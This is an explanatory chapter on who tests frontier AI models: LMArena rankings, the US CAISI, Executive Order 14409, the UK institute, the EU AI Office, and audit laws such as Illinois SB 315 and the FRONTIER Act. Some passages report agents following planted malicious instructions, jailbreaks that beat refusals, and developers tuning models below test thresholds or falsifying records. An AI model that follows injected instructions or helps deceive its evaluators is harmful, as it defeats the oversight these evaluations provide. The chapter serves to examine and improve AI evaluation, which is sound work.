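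LMArena is partly right, because fresh votes after release remove most or all of the inflation that comes from luck. If the site adds 27,000 new votes to the original 3,000, an excess of 10 points falls to about one, and if it throws the trial votes away, the excess disappears. But fresh votes don't correct for a company using 27 trials to learn what voters like. The winning variant may really be the best at pleasing LMArena's voters, as the experimental Maverick was, but no better at anything else. An equal right to submit models also doesn't help a university team that can afford to train only one.

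LMArena began as a research project at Berkeley and became a company around the time of the dispute. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, when it also shortened its name to Arena. It now sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers. It still lets developers test models privately before release. The simplest remedy would be to print beside each rating how many variants the developer tried, so that readers could correct for this themselves.

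The same correction applies to other tests. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the adapter once at each of six levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI advertised the highest score, 99.9%. The lowest was 96.7%, so choosing the highest made little difference, and readers know this because ARC Prize published all six scores. When a developer runs a test privately and announces one score, nobody outside the company knows how many others there were.

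## Governments as testers and gatekeepers

A government can test AI models itself, tell others how to test them, and decide who else may receive a model to test. A private evaluator can run its own tests and hope that others copy its methods, but only a government can stop a developer from sharing a model with an evaluator the developer wants to work with.

The power to decide who may run tests matters more for unreleased AI models than for cars. The US road safety regulator crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anyone who doubts its results can buy the same car and repeat the test, so the regulator doesn't need to decide who else may run one. An unreleased AI model isn't for sale, so whoever controls access to it also controls who can test it.

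Supporters of government testing argue that officials answer to voters, have access to classified information about weapons and don't need customers. Sceptics expect ministers to interfere, good engineers to work elsewhere, and national institutes to favour their own country's companies. Events in Washington and London in 2026 tested most of these claims.

### An institute without a law behind it

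CAISI, the US testing body, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. That year it also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's initial budget as $10 million and notes that it had no direct regulatory power. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports his complaint that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

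The testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, having renegotiated its older ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Many of these evaluations have never been made public. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

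These terms support part of the case for public testing. A private firm could hardly offer to check a model's answers against secret knowledge of nerve agents, and CAISI has no customers to please. But the agreements are voluntary, so CAISI depends on developers for access to models, much as METR does.

CAISI's mandate is also weaker than its place in government suggests, because as of July 2026 Congress had not written it into law. Representative Jay Obernolte wanted to make it a permanent unit of NIST, but for now the administration decides its duties. According to a Commerce Department statement, these include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the institute that measures the dangers of American models also has the job of arguing abroad against rules for them.

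CAISI's budget is small for this work. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. METR raised seven times as much in six months. For the six-day Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave the investigators free model use worth 4% of CAISI's budget.

### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The administration pushed Burns out after four days over ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises the Washington Post's account, in which the White House acted once it realised Burns had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through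 onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Recent employment at a developer is a conflict of interest, and a rule against it would be defensible, though it would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. Nobody announced such a rule. The reports also single out Anthropic, though Burns had worked at OpenAI too. The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time, and some officials believed this was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. If they were right, CAISI's staff could reasonably conclude that a finding in Anthropic's favour would be unwelcome.

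Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns as head of CAISI and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

### Measuring a rival's product

CAISI's best-known public work is on Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

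The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions that somebody else had planted where the agents would come across them during a user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

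Lutnick greeted the results as proof that American AI dominates. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office later praised CAISI for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Supporters who value the institute for making a rival's products look bad give it a reason to keep finding fault with them, though neither politician's statement is known to have influenced a score.

Some of CAISI's choices favoured the American models. It reported that GPT-5-mini, a cheap American model, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Claude Opus 4, then among the most expensive models on sale, would almost certainly have cost more than DeepSeek's. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were far more likely to repeat what it considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but it did not run a matching test for American political narratives.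 Defenders of open models also object that a company which downloads DeepSeek's model can add its own safeguards, so the 94% figure applies to the model as released and not necessarily as a careful business would use it.

The security findings may still be right, and outsiders are unusually well placed to check them. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them, and a sceptical laboratory in another country could repeat the jailbreak and count the refusals. That limits the damage national bias can do. The private benchmarks and CAISI's evaluations of unreleased American models are harder to check. CAISI published a further evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

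### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave security agencies the most sensitive testing. The order covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA first develop classified tests and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models reach the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers to hand over such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

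Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that a White House official said the testing framework was finished by its August deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. The public still doesn't know what the tests are or what the threshold is.

The threshold is kept secret for a good reason, since a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Suppose the NSA covers any model that completes six of ten simulated break-ins, but three of the ten are faulty and impossible to complete. A model that completes five would not be covered, even though it completed 71% of the working tasks. If the test were published, somebody would probably notice the fault within weeks.

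Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that research centres that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and take no money from AI developers. Under the proposal, the agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since no such criteria exist.

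The proposal would catch the faulty break-ins, which is a substantial benefit. It would do less about political pressure, because these centres depend on government contracts much as the Gujarat auditors depended on the plants they audited. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department, so a centre that embarrassed the NSA would be criticising part of its own sponsor.

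The framework is voluntary, but developers have seen the government restrict models without their agreement. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick instructed Anthropic to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing will remember this. It might cooperate to avoid a sudden ban, or decline because testing could give officials the evidence for one.

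### CAISI goes quiet

In the week after the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. In the report carried by Hindustan Times, the Wall Street Journal's sources also said that White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing job to a new group.

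OpenAI lobbied for CAISI and called publicly for it to have more money and responsibility. It may have done so because it thought CAISI was good at its job. OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised CAISI's technical skill, and the company has worked with it long enough to judge. But CAISI also had no power to delay a release, which may have suited OpenAI, and the company may have preferred it to the NSA.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI resume publishing where possible. He did not object to the NSA's role, but argued that the halt would also weaken private testers, because outside researchers build on CAISI's published findings. By August, other members of Congress were also asking about the halt.

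CAISI didn't stop publishing entirely. The news items on its NIST page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI must have finished the assessment after officials had told it to stop publishing. One exception doesn't prove that CAISI has a policy of publishing only on Chinese models, but such a policy would badly mislead people. If CAISI examined ten American and ten Chinese models and found serious flaws in half of each group, readers would hear of five flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones.

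NIST has also started to measure models through its AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026) reported on in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides. This exclusive data has the same strengths and weaknesses as ARC Prize's hidden tasks. A civilian standards agency is well suited to run such a service, and the platform could give the public some government measurements while CAISI publishes little.

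By October the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into White House offices, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

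Some people interviewed by the Associated Press argued that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. But a scientist who reports to the president's staff may still hesitate to write that a favoured company's model is dangerous, and outsiders would not know what had been left out.

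An elected administration can fairly claim a democratic mandate to choose what CAISI studies, how much it spends and which secrets it keeps. That mandate doesn't extend to the findings, because an election has no bearing on whether a model is safe. People trust government weather forecasters because politicians don't decide the forecasts. CAISI could claim the same trust if a law protected its director from dismissal and set a deadline for publishing whatever it could safely publish. Until then, its results deserve about as much trust as a reader has in the administration of the day. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the present administration has undermined that trust through contradictory policies, cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests.

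### What Britain's money buys

The UK AI Security Institute has no more legal power over developers than CAISI, but it has far more money. Its budget is around $80 million a year, judging by a comparison from the Associated Press, and Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body of its kind.

Some of that money paid for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main findings. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from under 9% in 2023, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Models finished hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. They also helped untrained people succeed at laboratory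 work that those people could not have done before.

To measure safeguards, the institute records how long its own experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. A minister can understand this measure, but it depends on the attackers' skill and luck. Despite the increase, the institute found a way past every system it tested.

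The report is a useful check on private measurements. It estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. METR's estimate for its own tasks, mostly in software, was 6.9-fold a year. The tasks and periods differ, so both figures could be right. But a government with only METR's estimate might have applied it to cyberattacks without knowing that someone had measured those directly.

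Britain has only a small frontier AI industry to protect, so its institute is more credible than an American one when it compares American companies with each other. For the same reason, almost everything the institute wants to test belongs to foreign companies.

### The American request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships with developers let it examine models that were jumps in capability for the whole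 industry.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Within two days, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. The official added that the companies were American and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

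A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. In public, the British government played down the request and said it was working closely with Washington. The timing was embarrassing because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York that week to present Britain to the United Nations as an "honest broker" on AI, with a leading role for the institute.

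The American official's explanation is hard to reconcile with the British having tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, unless US authorities had finished with it first. It is also unclear whether the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, but Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request, and UK officials told the Financial Times at the time that they saw a protectionist shift among the American companies themselves. After Lutnick's letter in June, Anthropic may have been careful about foreigners even without a new request. The institute did not know who had made the decision, so it had to work out whom to persuade.

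The request formally put Britain behind the United States in a queue, but in practice this can leave Britain no time to test a model before launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch. If the two governments test it at the same time, Britain has all 35 days. If Britain must wait for a 30-day American review, it has five days, and a two-week delay anywhere in the process means it will be testing a model that the public is already using.

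The White House reversed its position within three weeks. According to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the British early access to their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced it in London the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But Narayan was very confident, according to NDTV Profit, that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

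### Depending on another state's companies

A foreign institute that offends the US government can quickly lose access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas a private evaluator that offends one of these companies can still work with the other two. The British institute therefore has to consider how both the developer and the developer's government will react to its findings, and the government may object for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a trade dispute.

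No one has shown that the institute has softened its findings, and it has found a way past every system it tested, which counts against the idea. The danger is probably greatest in its choice of what to study. Reporting that American models are easy to jailbreak helps American companies fix them. Other countries would most need to know if a US agency had cleared a dangerous model, but reporting that would be far riskier for the institute.

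Narayan answered that Britain should develop more technology of its own. That would reduce its dependence if it worked, but frontier models are extremely expensive, and an institute testing a national champion would be tempted to go easy on it, as CAISI is with DeepSeek's American rivals. Testing models that anyone can download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, is cheaper and needs nobody's permission. But the most capable models are closed and American, so the institute would be measuring the dangers of models behind the frontier.

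Britain's best protection may be that its testing is useful to the Americans. The September request shut out an institute with eight times CAISI's budget when CAISI had no permanent director. Developers lost free expert testing of their models, and the US government lost a second opinion. Nobody has said that this is why the White House changed its mind, but Britain can make the argument again as long as its institute stays better than the alternatives.

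### A right to test in Brussels

The European Union can legally require companies to let it test their models, whereas Britain relies on their goodwill. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company complies when its documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, for example after a warning from the EU's panel of scientific experts. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

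A developer that wants European customers can't end its relationship with the AI Office over a finding it dislikes, so the Office doesn't have to worry about being invited back. The Office needs its power to make formal demands more as a threat than for daily use, since a company that expects a formal demand will often agree to an informal request.

The power is weaker before release because it depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. A developer can keep a model in its home country and use it internally or supply it only to American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A company could also face a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it. It would find a letter like the one Lutnick sent in June hard to defy, whatever the size of the European fine.

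The AI Office has the right to test models but doesn't yet have all the staff it needs. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, and in 2025 the Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help, covering subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. METR is one of its contractors. Hiring specialists is sensible while the Commission builds the evaluation capacity it has promised by 2027, but it brings back some of the dependence on AI companies that the law removed. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI at their invitation, and the AI Office may ask it for evidence against one of them. The Office could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning such cases to contractors that have no current access agreement with the company, if it can find ones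 with the necessary skills.

### The network of institutes

Government testers also work together. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

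The network's main practical output is a series of joint tests. In the first, in 2024, members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. In the second, in 2025, they tested models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. A third exercise examined AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These exercises matter because a country can't rely on another's evaluation until both know how far their methods differ. Joint testing also helps because evaluators in Kenya can judge a model's answers in Kiswahili much better than evaluators in California can.

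Joint testing could eventually limit the national bias of any one member. A finding that DeepSeek's models follow malicious instructions would be more credible in Jakarta if Singapore, Japan and France had reproduced it, and so would a similar finding about an American model. But the network has no power to obtain models for its members. It could run its first exercise without asking permission because Meta had released Llama for anyone to download.

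## Laws that require outside assessment, and who qualifies the assessors

A government that would rather not test models itself can pass a law requiring developers to hire an outside assessor. The law has to specify who must be assessed, by whom and against what standard. If it also attaches a consequence to the result, it can give authority even to a previously unknown auditor, because officials then have a legal reason to act on the report, whatever they think of the firm that wrote it.

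As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only U.S. state whose law requires independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The EU's voluntary code includes a rule on outside evaluators. Congress has a bill, and six companies have signed a pledge at the White House.

A hypothetical developer, Tern, shows how differently these would work. Tern earns $6 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI development in three years. In its published safety framework, it promises to run a biology test before every major release. Its new model passes, but the test consists of multiple-choice questions that fail to reveal that the model would give beginners real help with growing a deadly virus. Tern has kept its promise, and nobody there knows about the danger.

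### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies that sign it a recognised way to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Using the code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories, with two exceptions, to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

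Tern could skip outside assessment if its new model were "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model would have to score no higher on the relevant quick benchmarks, introduce no materially different way of causing harm, and have no known feature that adds to the risk. The reference can be any model that was on sale before the code came out in July 2025, even if no outsider assessed it, as long as Tern knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unacceptably risky. Tern's new model is much more capable than its old ones, so this exception doesn't apply.

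The other exception covers a developer that looks for evaluators but can't appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. This exception is realistic while evaluators are so scarce. It could also benefit a developer that offers terms no evaluator would accept, although the code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, time and resources.

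Tern decides for itself whether an evaluator is qualified. Under the code, the evaluator should have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and sound information security, and should promise to protect trade secrets. No public body approves the choice, but Tern has to explain it to the EU's AI Office. If Tern appoints nobody, it has to explain which exception applied.

On paper, evaluators have good access. Where appropriate, they get the model's internal activations, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Tern may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without permission. A rule like this would have prevented some of Epoch AI's trouble over FrontierMath.

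A virologist with the unrestricted model and a month to work would probably discover that it helps beginners. Tern must then delay the release until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, under criteria Tern writes itself. It must also send the AI Office a full report on the model, with any available report from the evaluator that confidentiality terms allow. The evaluator controls publication of its own findings. The AI Office may not get these reports until launch day, or up to 15 business days later if it considers Tern to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. It could still use its legal powers against Tern, but by then customers might have the model.

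### Illinois checks whether developers keep their promises

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The engrossed version, an official text from before final passage, requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

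Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid notes or copies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section lists topics a framework must cover, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds, but leaves most of the content to the developer. It also requires the developer to follow the framework it writes. Tern's framework covers biology, and Tern ran the test it had promised, so the auditor could honestly report that Tern has substantially complied. A good auditor might notice that the test is poor,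 but the act doesn't require an opinion on the test's quality.

Suppose instead that Tern had skipped the biology test. The auditor would very likely find out and have to describe the breach in its report. Tern would have 30 days to publish the report and a summary, and it could choose what to redact but would have to justify each redaction. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Tern earns $1 million about every hour and a half, so the public embarrassment would probably hurt it more than the fine.

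The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted report, and the version they can request is redacted too. The act gives them no clear right to demand an unredacted report, though its drafters evidently expected officials to hold some, because it exempts unredacted reports in their possession from freedom-of-information requests. An official who doubts a redaction has to rely on the developer's description of what it removed.

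California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither law requires an independent audit and that New York's does not protect whistleblowers. Tern could therefore publish its framework, run its poor test and release the model in either state without outside review. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California lets certain employees sue over retaliation. This would give some protection to an employee who spoke up about the test, but in this example nobody suspects that the test is worthless.

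### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add the opinion that Illinois leaves out. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsored it on 23 July. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. One that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

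An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, so it could fail Tern for using a bad test. It would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would have to describe any important limits on that access. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Tern couldn't negotiate over a draft that officials hadn't seen.

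The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard to measure. Suppose Tern's model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and the virus would do $10 trillion of damage. The model passes if the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.2%. One careful verifier might estimate the chance at 0.1% and pass the model, while another might estimate it at 0.3% and fail it, and no existing test could show which was right.

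An IVO that decided a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a full one. Violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a disaster is imminent. Tern's case supports Fathom's point, because a model that might help someone grow a virus next year is dangerous without being an obvious emergency.

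Licensed verification would also take years to begin. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of that year to write the licensing rules. If the first licence took another six months, Tern would have until mid-2029 to hire a verifier, and its first report could come at the end of 2029. The duty to hire one starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO that has room for clients, so an administration that disliked the law could delay it indefinitely by licensing nobody.

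The bill's future is uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cited a Politico report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would require audits of AI systems that help to build new models, the subject of METR's study at Anthropic. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan will be in the majority from January, but any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

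As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. That version could end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. The reworked version would override only less strict state laws.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

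Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If Tern signed, it could choose its own evaluator and set the scope of the evaluation. An evaluator asked only whether Tern's controls worked as intended might find that the biology test ran perfectly every time. An evaluator with a wider scope might find the danger, but would report it to the board, and the public might never learn of it.

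The accord still had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* also quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". A future Congress could use that to argue for such laws, because the companies have already accepted the principle of an outside check.

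| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Access guaranteed | Who reads the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developer, which explains its choice | No rule on fees; developer supplies resources | Model, information and time, as the risk requires | Developer and AI Office; evaluator controls publication | No release until the developer judges the risk acceptable |
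| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer in full; officials and public with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking its own framework |
| California and New York | No assessor required | Nobody | None | No outside report to read | State can still seek penalties for breaches of its law |
| FRONTIER bill, annual audit | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Materials, staff and systems | Developer in full; public with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million a day for a violation |
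| FRONTIER bill, licensed verifier | Developer, from a licensed list | Presumably developer, under rules not yet written | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Developer and Under Secretary together | Recommended fixes; possible suspension if disaster is imminent |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | Board committee | Committee makes sure the company fixes the problem |

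Wherever there is an outside assessor, the developer chooses it, so even an auditor whose fee can't depend on the result may hope to be hired again.

### An audit standard that doesn't exist yet

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, which developed over many decades. Nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI that developers, auditors and officials all accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objects that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that don't yet exist.

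The act is also vague about who qualifies as an auditor. A firm must show that it is competent, and its experience must include employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. An accounting firm that had hired two safety researchers for a year could plausibly claim to qualify, and so could METR. The engrossed text doesn't assign any official to approve auditors. If Tern picked a weak auditor, the attorney general could presumably argue in court that the audit didn't count, but only after a year had passed and the models were in use.

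Without a standard, readers can't easily know what an audit opinion means. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which would show how much the auditor had to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions mainly cover one system. It could report that, according to the records Tern supplied, the new model's safeguards work as Tern describes. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. It could report that Tern's biology tests are too weak for all its models, including those that only its staff use.

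AAL-3 requires the auditor to take even less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that Tern had deceived it about anything important, which is hard to do. If Tern had falsified one of its 400 internal test records, an auditor who checked 40 at random would have a 10% chance of picking it, and would have to check 380 to reach 95%. Even then, Tern might have left its worst test out of the records altogether.

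In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. METR's permanent place at Anthropic, which began in October, gives it much of the access that AAL-2 requires. Whether its work reaches that level depends on how much of the company it examines. OpenAI's narrower agreements fit the scale less well.

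The Illinois act doesn't specify an assurance level. An auditor working at AAL-1 and another working at AAL-2 could both report that Tern had substantially complied, and customers couldn't tell from that wording which level applied. Requiring auditors to state the level would be a simple improvement.

Annual audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when one of them is no longer met, for example when a developer changes the model. If Tern releases a major model every three months, an annual audit would cover the newest model for only about a quarter of the year.

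### Who would license the auditors?

Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for making them credible. These conditions are not legally binding, but they could become influential because an Illinois auditor looking for "best practices" has few other documents to cite. They would also help an evaluator refuse bad terms, provided its competitors refused them too.

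Brundage and colleagues propose a formal accreditation programme, with different grades and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body would be a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or other organisations that might win accreditation. They know the work better than almost anyone, but they have an interest in how high the entry requirements are.

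The federal bill would have the government license verifiers. A June draft would have done so too, but accounts of it differed. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the verifiers as "state-licensed", while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* named CAISI as the licensing body. The draft also shielded verifiers from liability, a protection that Trahan's office doesn't list in its summary of the July bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a new Virginia law only requires officials to study whether licensed verification would be feasible.

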